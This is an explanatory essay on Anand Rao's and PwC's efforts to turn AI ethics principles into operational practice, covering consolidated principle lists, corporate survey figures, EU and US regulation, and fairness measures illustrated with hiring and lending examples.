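# Anand Rao on moving from AI ethics principles to operational practice

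## Who is Anand Rao, and why did he think AI ethics principles were not enough?

Anand Rao is a computer scientist who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University's Heinz College. He was previously the global artificial intelligence leader at PwC, the accounting and consulting network, where he wrote and spoke about AI ethics principles around 2021. An AI ethics principle is a short, general statement of how people should build or use AI, such as "AI should be fair". Companies, governments and international bodies had already published many of them. Rao and his PwC colleagues held that these principles largely agree, and that the harder work is turning them into processes that staff follow, roles assigned to named people and checks that systems must pass.

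Rao came to AI ethics from engineering. According to his Carnegie Mellon University faculty profile, *Anand Rao*, he took a doctorate in AI at the University of Sydney and became chief research scientist at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute. There he studied multi-agent systems, in which several programs act independently and have to take account of one another. His best-known research concerns the belief-desire-intention architecture, a way of designing such programs. Each program stores information about its surroundings (beliefs), outcomes to bring about (desires) and the plans it is committed to (intentions), and uses all three to choose its next action. In 2007 the field's research community gave him its award for the most influential paper of the decade. At PwC he led a team that built AI systems for banks, insurers, hospitals and manufacturers, and advised their executives.

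Rao worked on responsible AI with his colleague Ilana Golbin, whom PwC (2025) lists under her present name, Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld, as a principal in its US "Trust AI" practice. Another colleague, Maria Luciana Axente, led PwC's responsible AI work in the United Kingdom. Golbin and Axente wrote the two 2021 articles on how far the published principles overlap; Rao was not a co-author.

PwC sells advice on this subject, and on one of its service pages it offers to "assess your end-to-end needs, and design a solution". It gains when executives believe that a published principle is only the start and that the rest takes expert help. That belief may still be true, and consultants do see the inside of many companies. But PwC's commercial interest is a reason to check its account of how common the problem is against figures that other people collected. Its writers also had little incentive to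 ask whether a company could manage with something cheaper.

### From a principle to a working practice

Suppose a bank announces that its AI will treat customers fairly. Its data scientists build a model to score home-loan applications, their manager judges the model by how well it predicts defaults, and the bank starts using it. Nobody is assigned to compare refusal rates between groups of applicants, and nobody has decided how large a difference is acceptable. The bank may sincerely intend to be fair and still run an unfair model for years without finding out.

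Responsible AI is the practice of building and using AI with attention to its effects on people as well as its accuracy. In the bank's case, it would need at least one control, meaning a required check, document or approval that prevents or detects a specific failure, such as a comparison of refusal rates that somebody has to sign before launch. It would also need governance, the rules that settle who decides about an AI system, on what evidence, and who checks. Applicants and economic conditions change, so a single test before launch would not be enough. The work has to continue throughout the AI lifecycle, which runs from scoping and design through building, testing and deployment to monitoring and retirement.

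Rao used a home loan as an example in Fiddler AI's *Responsible AI Podcast with Anand Rao*, an interview published by a company that sells model-monitoring software. He said that a customer who asks why the bank refused a loan should get an adequate explanation, perhaps including the factors the bank examined, how far the application fell short and what the customer could do about it. "I was just using the model" is no defence. He also hoped that the term "responsible AI" would fall out of use, since no consultant could tell a client that they were doing AI irresponsibly.

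According to Rao, most organisations talked about responsible AI but in practice were still experimenting. The reasons he gave were that "there is no right tooling, no regulations, too many frameworks, too many documents". Without suitable tools, a team that wants to test for bias has to invent its own test. Without regulation, there is no deadline and no outside body to say how much testing is enough. When there are too many frameworks, somebody must read and compare them before any work begins. Rao added that companies were "loath to get onto yet another new bandwagon", so he borrowed from risk procedures that banks already used.

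Schiff, Rakova and colleagues had reached a similar diagnosis in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020), which described a "principles-to-practices gap" between the principles an organisation endorses and what its staff do. They offered five explanations. AI affects people in more ways than engineers usually consider. Responsibility is spread over so many people that no one holds it. Engineers and social scientists frame the problems differently. There are too many tools. Finally, company routines and norms get in the way.

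Rao said there was no *right* tooling, while Schiff and colleagues complained of a glut, citing a review that had already found 106 tools and methods for responsible AI. They said few people had tested these tools in real companies, and many came without instructions that an ordinary team could follow. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can have many tools to choose from and none it can readily use.

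The sharper disagreement is about companies' motives. Schiff and colleagues report that some critics think companies publish principles to protect their reputations and steer scrutiny away from business decisions. On that view, the gap between principles and practice is deliberate, and better tools would do little to close it. Schiff and colleagues prefer a more charitable reading, in which a company is made up of competing groups, some with real ethical concerns and some without. Rao's diagnosis is even more charitable, as one might expect from someone whose clients were these companies. He describes firms as willing to put their principles into practice but hampered. Of the obstacles he lists, only the lack of regulation would also apply to an unwilling firm.

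### The figures behind the diagnosis

In November 2021, Rao wrote in AIwire's *Building and Implementing Responsible AI* that only 25 per cent of businesses had processes fully enabled by AI and only 20 per cent had an ethical AI framework. He gave no source. The most likely one is a 2020 PwC survey of 1,018 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and India, published in 2021 as *Responsible AI – Maturing from theory to practice*. In the Japanese edition, *責任あるAI*, 251 of the executives, or just under 25 per cent, reported that their company had built AI into a wide range of its operations, which is somewhat weaker than "fully enabled". One company in five had an ethical framework for AI within its policies and procedures.

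The first number could also come from a survey of 1,032 US executives in October 2020, which PwC's *2021 AI Predictions* describes. According to PwC's *Navigating the top 5 AI trends facing your business*, a quarter of those executives reported widespread adoption. The four-country survey is still the better match because it includes both the quarter and the one in five.

It also shows the gap more clearly than Rao's two percentages do. More than half of the companies had formal policies or principles for AI's ethical problems, but only 19 per cent had a formally documented accountability process that reported to everyone concerned. Another 29 per cent had a formal process that started only after something had gone wrong. Only 27 per cent of respondents were sure they could explain or justify a decision made by AI in their part of the business. PwC named inconsistency as the greatest barrier,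 because companies set up codes of conduct or ethics boards as separate initiatives that didn't work together. That is closer to the muddled responsibility that Schiff and colleagues described than to the list Rao gave in the interview.

### What later surveys found

The most detailed later test is *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Stanford University and Accenture, a consultancy that competes with PwC. In February and March 2024, they surveyed senior executives with insight into their company's decisions on responsible AI. The survey covered 1,000 companies in about twenty countries, each with annual revenue above roughly half a billion dollars. Its 39 questions produced two scores from 0 to 100, an organisational score for plans, policies, leadership and training, and an operational score for what a company has done to its systems,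 such as reducing bias or defending against attacks.

| | Organisational score | Operational score |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Policies, risk processes, leadership, training | Safeguards against the risks the company itself named |
| How it counts | Partial credit in steps of 25 points | 100 points for a safeguard fully in place, otherwise 0 |
| Companies at the top level (87.5 and above) | 9% | 0.8% |

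No company reached the top level for both organisation and operations. Most were at the fourth of five levels for organisation, but the mean operational score was around 35, and 7 per cent of companies scored zero. A score of 35 means that a company had fully introduced about a third of the safeguards relevant to the risks it had itself identified, so the results measure the gap Rao had described three years earlier.

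The ratio between 9 and 0.8 per cent means less than it seems to, because part of the difference comes from the scoring, which gives half marks to a half-developed policy but none to a half-introduced safeguard. The study is also not entirely independent of PwC, since Reuel and colleagues drew on its 2019 and 2021 reports to define the organisational side. However, the likely biases mostly make the companies look better. Executives were describing their own employers, and the sample favoured firms that had already identified AI risks or expected to face regulation within five years. Small companies were left out, so the results don't cover them.

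Later surveys are less detailed but suggest progress. In autumn 2025 PwC asked 310 US business leaders, all directors or above, where their organisations stood. About 61 per cent chose the two most advanced of four stages, in which responsible AI is part of core operations and decisions. Half said that the difficulty of translating principles into scaled, operational processes was one of their main barriers (they could pick up to three). These groups total more than 100 per cent of the sample, so at least about one respondent in ten must have reported an advanced stage and still named this barrier.

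There is some reason to discount such self-descriptions. VentureBeat's *73% of organizations are embracing gen AI* reported that 11 per cent of respondents to an earlier PwC survey said they had put all eleven listed responsible AI capabilities in place, but PwC suspected that many were overestimating their progress. The Irish Times' *Responsible artificial intelligence practices still ‘in their infancy’ across Irish firms* (2026) gives PwC figures showing that, averaged over a range of measures, 49 per cent of US respondents called their organisation "very effective" at putting responsible AI into practice, compared with 23 per cent in Ireland. Some of that gap may exist because Irish respondents rated themselves more modestly.

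Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of AI statistics, includes results from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey on responsible AI in businesses. The share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24 to 11 per cent in 2025, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Practice changed more slowly, with the average company rising from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-level scale, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. At level 2 a company is still integrating its practices, and at level 3 all the necessary ones are in place.

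Rao's explanation has held up less well than his description. The main obstacles in the *AI Index Report 2026* are gaps in knowledge (59 per cent), limited budgets (48 per cent) and uncertainty about regulation (41 per cent). Rao did not list knowledge or money. The surplus of documents he complained about does seem to persist. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) examined nine published reviews of research on AI governance and found many references to frameworks, but few descriptions of mechanisms that a company could use.

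### Did regulation force the issue?

Rao expected the missing regulation to arrive soon and to force both standardisation and action. The European Union passed a broad law, the AI Act, in 2024. Its most demanding requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, those used where an error could seriously harm people's safety or rights. Many of these systems must be evaluated before they go on the market. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

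A week before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that already fall under safety law, such as medical devices, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts the start in 2028. A bank that scores home-loan applicants, Rao's own example, therefore has sixteen months longer than the original Act allowed before the European duties for such systems apply.

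The delay covers only part of the Act. The first prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and obligations on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The amendment also added prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. But none of these rules requires the bank to compare its refusal rates.

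We don't yet know whether the high-risk duties will bring the action Rao predicted. Reuel and colleagues found that companies more exposed to regulation scored lower on both of their scales, and suggest that such companies face a more complicated task. This correlation counts against the idea that the prospect of a law is enough to make companies act, though it can't show that regulation holds them back.

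Standardisation has meanwhile advanced partly through voluntary standards and frameworks. HaystackID's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps* reports the McKinsey data, in which 36 per cent of organisations said their practice had been influenced by ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI management standard published in December 2023, and 33 per cent named the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. The most widely cited legal influence, at 60 per cent, was the EU's general data protection regulation, which had been in force for three years when Rao was lamenting the absence of rules.

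## What do the many sets of AI ethics principles have in common?

Rao complained that there were too many frameworks, and his colleagues at PwC tried to reduce them to one list. *A practical guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2019 PwC brochure that lists Rao as its first contact, counted more than 70 documents of ethical principles for AI. By June 2021 the count had passed 90 sets, from governments, international bodies, companies, non-governmental organisations and the Vatican. *9 ethical AI principles for organizations to follow* (Golbin and Axente, 2021) reported that these sets contained over 200 principles, which PwC had consolidated into nine. In August, *Ethical AI* (Axente and Golbin, 2021) gave similar totals but listed ten consolidated principles.

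Rao had also worked on related papers. *Responsible AI* (Golbin, Rao and colleagues, 2020) is a six-page primer for the legal community, published in the proceedings of a big data conference a year before the consolidation reached business readers. It does not seem to be the source of the nine or the ten principles, because Axente was not among its four authors and the August article does not include it in its reference list.

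Rao, Golbin and Axente contributed to *Comprehensive AI governance needed*, a paper from PwC and the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group. In it, Bonduelle, Enkhtur and colleagues tabulated eleven initiatives, including an EU white paper and a statement by radiology associations. Their table shows what was available, from ethical principles to technical tools, but not what the principles had in common.

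### The ten principles

In condensed form, Axente and Golbin's definitions run as follows.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can find out how a model reaches its decisions and, in high-risk cases, why it made a particular one. Organisations disclose which algorithms make decisions about individuals. |
| Reliability and robustness | The system stays within its design limits and gives consistent, repeatable results. |
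| Security | The organisation protects its systems and data from cyber threats, including in tools that run in the cloud or through other companies. |
| Accountability | A specific person or group answers for the ethical consequences of using or misusing a model. |
| Beneficiality | Developers consider the common good, especially sustainability, cooperation and openness. |
| Privacy | People know what data the organisation collects and why, can manage its use and can seek redress. |
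| Human agency | The higher the ethical risk, the more people oversee the system and intervene in it. |
| Lawfulness | Everyone involved obeys the law at every stage of the AI lifecycle. |
| Fairness | The system shows no bias against groups or individuals. |
| Safety | The system does not threaten anyone's physical safety or mental integrity. |

Axente and Golbin did not explain where the tenth principle came from. PwC's 2021 report on its four-country survey lists nine principles, which match the August list except that the report combines reliability, robustness and security in one entry, while the August article lists security separately. *Responsible AI* (2021), by consultants at PwC Malaysia, had already separated security from robustness in July. So the change from nine to ten probably reflects a different way of dividing the same material, not a new point of agreement.

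The OECD's AI principles, the best-known of the source documents, divide it differently again. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted them in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. The G20 countries followed the OECD in June 2019. The *Technical Briefing* on AI and ethics lists "robustness, security and safety" as a single OECD principle, while PwC splits these concerns into two principles in its list of nine and three in its list of ten. The OECD also puts fairness and privacy together under human rights and democratic values, while PwC separates them. The number of principles in a list is therefore a poor guide to how much it agrees with other lists.

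### Knowledge and behaviour

Golbin and Axente divided their list into epistemic principles, which concern knowledge, and general principles, which concern behaviour. Epistemic principles, including interpretability and reliability, describe what an organisation must be able to know before it can judge whether a system meets the other principles.

They come first because, without them, the bank with the home-loan model could not tell from a test whether its model was fair. If the model's answers are erratic, it could pass a fairness test one day and fail the same test a few days later. If nobody can interpret the model, it could pass both times while relying on a factor that the law forbids.

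The general principles cover how a system, and the people responsible for it, should behave when a moral choice comes up. They include accountability, privacy and human agency. Golbin and Axente consider the principles valid in many cultures and places.

The division makes sense as an order of work, because a team that leaves interpretability until the end will have trouble checking anything else. It works less well as a classification. Rao's refused loan applicant should get an explanation for the applicant's own benefit, whether or not it also helps the bank test its model, so interpretability is a rule of behaviour as well. Security is hard to classify too. It presumably counted as epistemic while it shared an entry with reliability, but in August Axente and Golbin placed it among the eight principles that guide decisions. They could reasonably have left it where it was, because an attacker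 who tampers with a model's data can also make the test results worthless.

### Which organisations favour which principles?

PwC sorted the sets by company, type of organisation, sector and region. Golbin and Axente reported that every kind of organisation gave priority to fairness. Safety was more common in industries that deal with physical assets than in those that deal with information, since a faulty robot is more likely to injure someone than a faulty product recommendation is. Lawfulness appeared mostly in the principles of government agencies, associations and consortiums. All organisations have to obey the law, but few treated doing so as an ethical principle. PwC itself does, and the principles in the AI policy it now applies across its own firms start with compliance.

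Golbin and Axente gave no percentages. *The Proliferation of AI Ethics Principles* (Dotan, 2021) summarises five academic reviews and gives some comparable figures. Fairness is near the top in every review that counted it, though some documents leave it out. Anna Jobin and colleagues found justice or fairness in 81 per cent of 84 documents, and Thilo Hagendorff found it in 82 per cent of 22.

In another of the five reviews, Yi Zeng and colleagues searched 27 sets of principles for keywords. They found that companies mentioned privacy and security much less than other authors did, while governments mentioned accountability much less. Dotan suggests that these differences may arise because organisations say least about the subjects that are most sensitive for them. Keyword counts can't prove a motive, but if she is right, a principle's absence from a company's list may be worth investigating.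 PwC's consolidation hides such absences by merging everyone's lists.

### How PwC made its list

Very little is public about PwC's method, so an outsider cannot repeat the count. Neither article lists all the documents, gives a rule for choosing them or explains how the team decided that two differently worded principles were the same. The Australian edition of the August article, PwC's *Ten principles for ethical AI*, prints its references, which are a link to the June article and five examples: the European Union's draft ethics guidelines, the OECD principles, a World Economic Forum project, a page about the AI company DeepMind and the Vatican's Rome Call.

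The totals are also puzzling, because 200 principles across 90 sets is only a little over two per set, fewer than the OECD's set contains. Most likely, the 200 are what remained after the team removed duplicates. If so, the team did much of the merging before it arrived at the first number PwC published. The 2021 report gives a different starting figure, more than 100 principles from international bodies and companies, but also ends with nine.

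A more serious problem is that the claim of consensus is partly circular. Axente and Golbin wrote that the ten principles enjoy broad agreement because they align with accepted definitions of human rights and with international treaties. But according to the June article, PwC derived the principles partly from human rights, declarations and treaties, along with its survey of existing codes. A list built this way will match human rights law, so the match is not evidence of agreement among the 90 documents. For example, lawfulness is among the core principles even though, by Golbin and Axente's own account, few organisations recognise it as an ethical principle. There may be good reasons to include it, but doing so makes the list partly a recommendation.

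### How it compares with other reviews

The closest academic counterpart is *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 Harvard study by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues. They took 36 documents, well under half of PwC's number, and they published their selection rules. Each document had to represent the views of an organisation, come from relatively senior staff and be an official publication in English, Chinese, French, German or Spanish. Documents with many contributors needed a wide range of experts. The researchers then read and coded the texts by hand and, as Dotan reports, found eight themes:

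- fairness and non-discrimination, in 100 per cent of the documents
- privacy, 97 per cent
- accountability, 97 per cent
- transparency and explainability, 94 per cent
- safety and security, 81 per cent
- professional responsibility, 78 per cent
- human control of technology, 69 per cent
- promotion of human values, 69 per cent

Most of PwC's ten principles fit fairly easily under these headings, though lawfulness and reliability have no headings of their own. PwC's list has no principle called professional responsibility, which more than three-quarters of the Harvard documents included. That gap is surprising because the list is for companies, whose staff are the professionals the principle would apply to.

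Harvard's percentages also show which principles are more common, which PwC's numbered list does not. Fairness appeared in all of the documents, but human control was missing from almost a third. A company that reads Axente and Golbin's article would think the two were equally well established.

*Worldwide AI Ethics*, a 2023 review by Corrêa and colleagues, covered 200 guidelines, around twice as many as PwC. Yilma (2025), in *From Principles to Process*, cites it among surveys that have documented hundreds of initiatives. But a larger sample doesn't settle how many principles there are. The reviews that Dotan describes covered between six and 84 documents and identified between five and eleven themes. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, who arrived at five, began with the four established principles of medical ethics and added "explicability", so their starting point shaped the result.

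The breadth of a category also affects how common a principle appears to be. Jobin and colleagues found sustainability in 17 per cent of their documents. Hagendorff grouped sustainability with the common good and well-being, and found the combined theme in 73 per cent of his. The samples differ, but a broad category tends to cover more documents than a narrow one. PwC's "beneficiality" is a broad category that includes sustainability, cooperation and openness.

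### Do the same words mean the same thing?

Jobin and colleagues found that the documents they reviewed converged on principles but differed on how to interpret them, why they mattered and how to carry them out. Fjeld and colleagues identified eight common themes and also found differences in implementation within them.

PwC's own texts differ on what fairness requires. The August article defines a fair system as one whose behaviour shows no bias against groups or individuals. The Japanese edition of the 2021 report also requires developers not to use datasets that contain discriminatory bias. Suppose the bank trains its model on thirty years of lending records, some of them from loan officers who discriminated, and corrects for the discrimination so well that the finished model shows none. The bank has met the August definition but broken the Japanese edition's rule about data. Since one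 firm used "fairness" in two senses within a year, the 90 organisations are unlikely to all mean the same thing by it.

Rao and his co-authors recognised that some of the disagreement comes from real differences in values. Bonduelle and colleagues wrote that societies strike different balances between the individual and the state, or between privacy and convenience. They noted that payment by facial recognition was spreading in China while EU regulators were considering limits on the technology. Both sides could still endorse a principle called "privacy". Axente and Golbin acknowledged that the ten principles are broad enough to be widely accepted but hard to apply without more detail. They proposed working out what the principles mean for each system and its setting.

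### Is a common list worth having?

Kinfe Yilma, a legal scholar at the University of Leeds, doubts that principles will achieve much by themselves. In January 2024, an inventory kept by the organisation AlgorithmWatch held 173 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Their authors rarely engaged with one another, and no institution existed to sort through the guidelines or settle what the principles meant. Yilma compares them with "Internet bills of rights", declarations of digital rights that activists, companies and some governments drew up over two decades. Many followed Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about surveillance, and then interest faded. Yilma expects AI principles to fall into disuse too, unless a lasting and legitimate process clarifies and sustains them.

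This directly challenges Rao's programme. Yilma thinks it is problematic to build principles into technology while their meaning is still disputed, since a bank that designs a check around a vague word may end up precisely measuring something nobody agreed to. His alternative is hard to assess because he doesn't specify how the new process would work, and a company with a model to launch next month can't wait for it.

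The European Union offers some support for his view. Its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI came out in 2019, two years before the proposal for the AI Act, and Yilma regards such principles as a temporary stage on the way to law. The institution behind these guidelines could legislate. In many other countries, principles still take the place of legislation, and he finds it unclear how far the sets written by civil society groups have influenced any law.

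Dotan objects to searching for a core list at all. She argues that different reviewers will keep finding different cores, and that a review of the reviews would only repeat the problem. Most of the documents come from North America and Europe, and Hagendorff found that men wrote most of those he examined. If everyone adopted the documents' common elements, a small elite would be setting the rules for people who had no say in them. PwC is open to this criticism because the August article's full title refers to ten principles that "the world (mostly) agrees on", and neither article breaks the results down by region.

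The OECD principles partly address the complaint about representation. Forty-two countries initially backed them, and the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, took them up within weeks. *Emerging principles*, from Socitm, a British association of public-sector technology managers, describes them as "a common ethical baseline". DCO (2025), an intergovernmental body for digital cooperation, likewise argues that agreed principles can bridge differences between regions. But governments can endorse principles without the consent of the people AI systems affect, and countries can sign a general statement while intending to do very different things.

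The best argument for a common list is the more modest one that it might stop organisations from cherry-picking principles, a hope Dotan mentions. The list needn't be unique or complete to do that. Privacy, accountability, fairness and some form of transparency appear in most of the documents in both the Harvard study and Hagendorff's. If a company's own principles omit one of them, a customer or regulator can ask why. PwC's list is good enough for that purpose, even though its method is undocumented, and comparing principles with it would reveal the omissions that Zeng and colleagues found among companies and governments.

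## How does a general principle become a specific requirement?

A data scientist who is told to make a hiring model fair still doesn't know what to measure. Golbin and Axente wrote in June 2021 that the word leaves open the "who, what, where and how". They proposed contextualisation, which means settling those details for each system, place and set of affected people. In an August article they added traceability, the ability to follow a design decision back to the organisational value and human right that justify it.

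### From affected people to a written reason

Neither article includes a worked example, so this one is invented. A company wants a model to screen job applications and begins by identifying the people the model will affect. It can easily identify recruiters and hiring managers because they work there, but it is more likely to overlook rejected applicants, whom it may never deal with again.

Next, the company finds out what these people value and where their values conflict. Managers may want the model to mark down applicants with gaps in their employment history, believing that they leave sooner. An applicant who spent three years looking after a child will disagree. The articles don't cover how a company should find out what applicants think.

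Golbin and Axente then divide the local influences on a principle into "compliance ethics", meaning laws and regulations, and "beyond compliance ethics", meaning social and cultural norms. A company can weigh a norm against the burden of following it, but it must at least meet its legal duties. In Britain, marking down applicants for career gaps could fall under the Equality Act 2010, which covers indirect discrimination, where a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage. More women than men take time off to raise children, so the company might have to show that its rule was a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Telling rejected applicants what counted against them may be only a social expectation, depending on the country.

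Finally, the company links each decision to a human right and to one of its own values. It might record that it removed career gaps from the model because of the right to non-discrimination and its stated commitment to hiring on merit. This step can expose decisions made for no good reason, such as keeping data in the model only because it was already in the database.

Axente and Golbin suggest that these links will help resolve conflicts, and that regulators, employees and customers may give the company "the benefit of the doubt" if something goes wrong. They give no evidence that these groups respond this way. The links will settle some conflicts, but people who want opposite decisions can often appeal to the same right, and in disputes about fairness they usually do.

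### Rao and Golbin on bias and fairness

Rao had already taken up this problem with Golbin in *What is fair when it comes to AI bias?*, an article from about 2019 in PwC's magazine strategy+business. They define bias as discrimination for or against a group, whether conscious or not, and say it can enter a system through skewed data or through an algorithm that fails to correct for it. They describe fairness as "a social construct". People who call an algorithm biased are often judging it by one definition of fairness.

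The distinction helps a company tell a fault in its data from a disagreement about its standards, but it is less clear-cut than Rao and Golbin imply. Saying that a model discriminates requires some idea of how it ought to treat the two groups, so a finding of bias also depends on a choice of standard.

Rao and Golbin's main example is a credit card company whose model sorts applicants into good and bad risks, and whose leaders want to treat men and women fairly. A true positive is a good risk whom the model rates as good, and a false positive is a bad risk whom it rates as good. The risk team wants few false positives because each one may cost the company money, while the marketing team wants to issue as many cards as possible. Since no setting fully satisfies both teams, Rao and Golbin tell them to find a balance that everyone can accept and that fits the company's ethics and business goals.

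That is a conflict between two commercial aims, and the company could resolve it without making the model any fairer to women. The example also doesn't directly address false negatives, the creditworthy applicants whom the model turns down. Applicants have most reason to resent these mistakes, and a company that looks only at its losses on bad loans won't see them.

Rao and Golbin's college admissions example is closer to the ethical problem. A college can't fully provide both fair treatment and fair outcomes. Fair treatment means judging every candidate by the same measures, such as test scores and grades alone. Fair outcomes may mean slightly different requirements for students from disadvantaged backgrounds, who may not have had the same access to education.

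They want business leaders and data scientists to choose the definition together, before building the model, and offer six questions for the discussion:

- What decision will the algorithm help to make?
- Which decision maker or part of the business will use it?
- Which attributes, such as gender or race, need protection?
- Which individuals and groups will feel the consequences?
- Can the company clearly describe the steps it took to treat them fairly?
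- How will it explain the decision-making process to the main stakeholders?

These are sensible questions, but a team could answer all six and still not have a requirement it could test, because none of them requires the team to choose a measure of fairness or set the largest acceptable difference between groups.

### A hiring example

This invented example shows why the choice of measure matters. A company receives applications from 100 men and 100 women. Sixty of the men and 40 of the women are qualified, and the model selects applicants as follows.

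| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 54 of 60 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| All applicants selected | 58 of 100 | 42 of 100 |
| Qualified share of those selected | 93% | 86% |

The model is fair by its error rates, since qualified women and men are equally likely to be selected, and so are unqualified women and men. But it looks unfair by its selection rates, because women are selected 0.72 times as often as men (42 divided by 58), below the 0.8 that US agencies use as a warning level under the "four-fifths rule". A hiring manager might also notice that the women on the shortlist are slightly less likely to be qualified than the men.

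Better predictions would not raise the ratio to 0.8. A perfect model would select 60 men and 40 women, for a ratio of 0.67, which is lower than the current ratio. If the company still selected its 58 men, along with all 40 qualified women and six unqualified ones, the ratio would be 0.79. To reach 0.8 by selecting fewer men, it would have to turn away all four unqualified men and two qualified ones.

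All of this assumes that the company judged accurately who was qualified. If it relied on past appraisals by managers who underrated women, part of the difference between 60 and 40 is an error in the data. Equal error rates would then hide the bias, because the company would be counting some qualified women as unqualified. Rao and Golbin warn about this kind of skewed data, and the company needs to look for it before choosing between measures.

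### Is the four-fifths rule still in force?

Golbin and Axente used the rule to show how one country turns fairness into a number. They wrote that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work, "requires" equal opportunity as measured by selection rates. That is too strong, because federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths only as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group. The employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is related to the job. A ratio above four-fifths can also indicate adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant.

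The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. The guidelines are now close to losing the EEOC's support. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional in a legal opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Title VII is the part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act that covers employment, and disparate-impact liability means that an employer can violate it through a practice with unequal effects, even without intending to discriminate. The office argues that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It would limit disparate-impact liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

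According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to withdraw its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December, so the guidelines are still in effect.

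Even if the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, Title VII's provisions on disparate impact will remain, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can enforce them. The withdrawal would not change how other federal agencies apply the guidelines. Some states and cities also require bias audits of automated hiring tools. Employers would therefore still have reason to calculate the ratio, but less official guidance on how to defend a low one.

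The law also limits what the invented company can do about its 0.72. Since 1991 Title VII has prohibited different cut-off scores for men and women on employment tests, so lowering the pass mark for women is probably not an option. The Office of Legal Counsel discusses a related case, *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had broken Title VII, because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. It would be safer for the company to ask whether the model measures what the job needs. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, regards this as the central question about any screening tool under civil rights law. She is a former chair of the EEOC and defends the disparate-impact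 rules that the Justice Department wants to narrow.

### Does choosing one definition violate the others?

Rao and Golbin say that there are at least 20 mathematical definitions of fairness and that choosing one violates "some aspect of the others". Well-known theorems support only a narrower version of this claim.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that risk scores for two groups can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the model predicts perfectly or the outcome is equally common in both groups. The first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that about 70 per cent of the people with a score of 70 per cent have the predicted outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people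 who do not have it also receive the same average score in both groups. Even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates of the outcome.

Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of tools that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. In terms of the hiring example, let *p* be the qualified share of a group's applicants and *q* the qualified share of those selected. Counting the people selected gives:

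share of unqualified selected = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/*q* × share of qualified selected

For the men this is 60/40 × 4/54 × 0.9, or 10 per cent. For the women it is 40/60 × 6/36 × 0.9, also 10 per cent. If the company wants *q* to be 93 per cent for women too, and still wants to select 90 per cent of the qualified women, the share of unqualified women it selects must fall to about 4 per cent, so the error rates are no longer equal. The number of women selected also falls, to about 39, which takes the selection ratio further below four-fifths. The conflict disappears if *p* is the same for both groups or if the model never selects anyone unqualified.

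Rao and Golbin are therefore right about many practical cases, since groups often differ and models make mistakes. But their claim is false as a general statement, because some definitions are always compatible. For example, a model with equal error rates also gives qualified men and women the same chance, which is itself a definition of fairness. The theorems also don't support their further conclusion that no decision can be fair to everyone. Someone who thinks fairness requires only an equal chance for the qualified will find nothing unfair in the hiring example, as long as the company has measured qualifications properly.

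The theorems show the limits of traceability. The company could trace either equal error rates or equal selection rates to the right to non-discrimination, so even a complete record would not show that it had chosen well. The record is still worth keeping because an applicant or a regulator can see which definition the company used and challenge that choice.

### Can a company settle the conflict once?

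Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI: The Good, the Bad, the AI*, object to treating such conflicts as trade-offs. They write about the tension between the business value of AI and its risks, so their objection applies more directly to the credit card company's marketing and risk teams than to definitions of fairness. They argue that when a company looks for the best balance, its answer is always out of date, because technology, regulation and competition change while the company is putting it into practice. They recommend managing the tension continually by accepting it, shifting the emphasis over time, governing risky uses more strictly than others, or finding designs that serve both aims.

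Jafari and colleagues also claim to prove that trade-off thinking makes the tension grow without end. The proof is weak because its equation for the change in tension multiplies absolute values, which can't be negative, so it assumes the increase it is supposed to demonstrate. One of the strategies they recommend, maximising value while keeping risk below a fixed limit, is itself a trade-off. They acknowledge that the framework still needs large-scale testing, though twelve experts rated it favourably.

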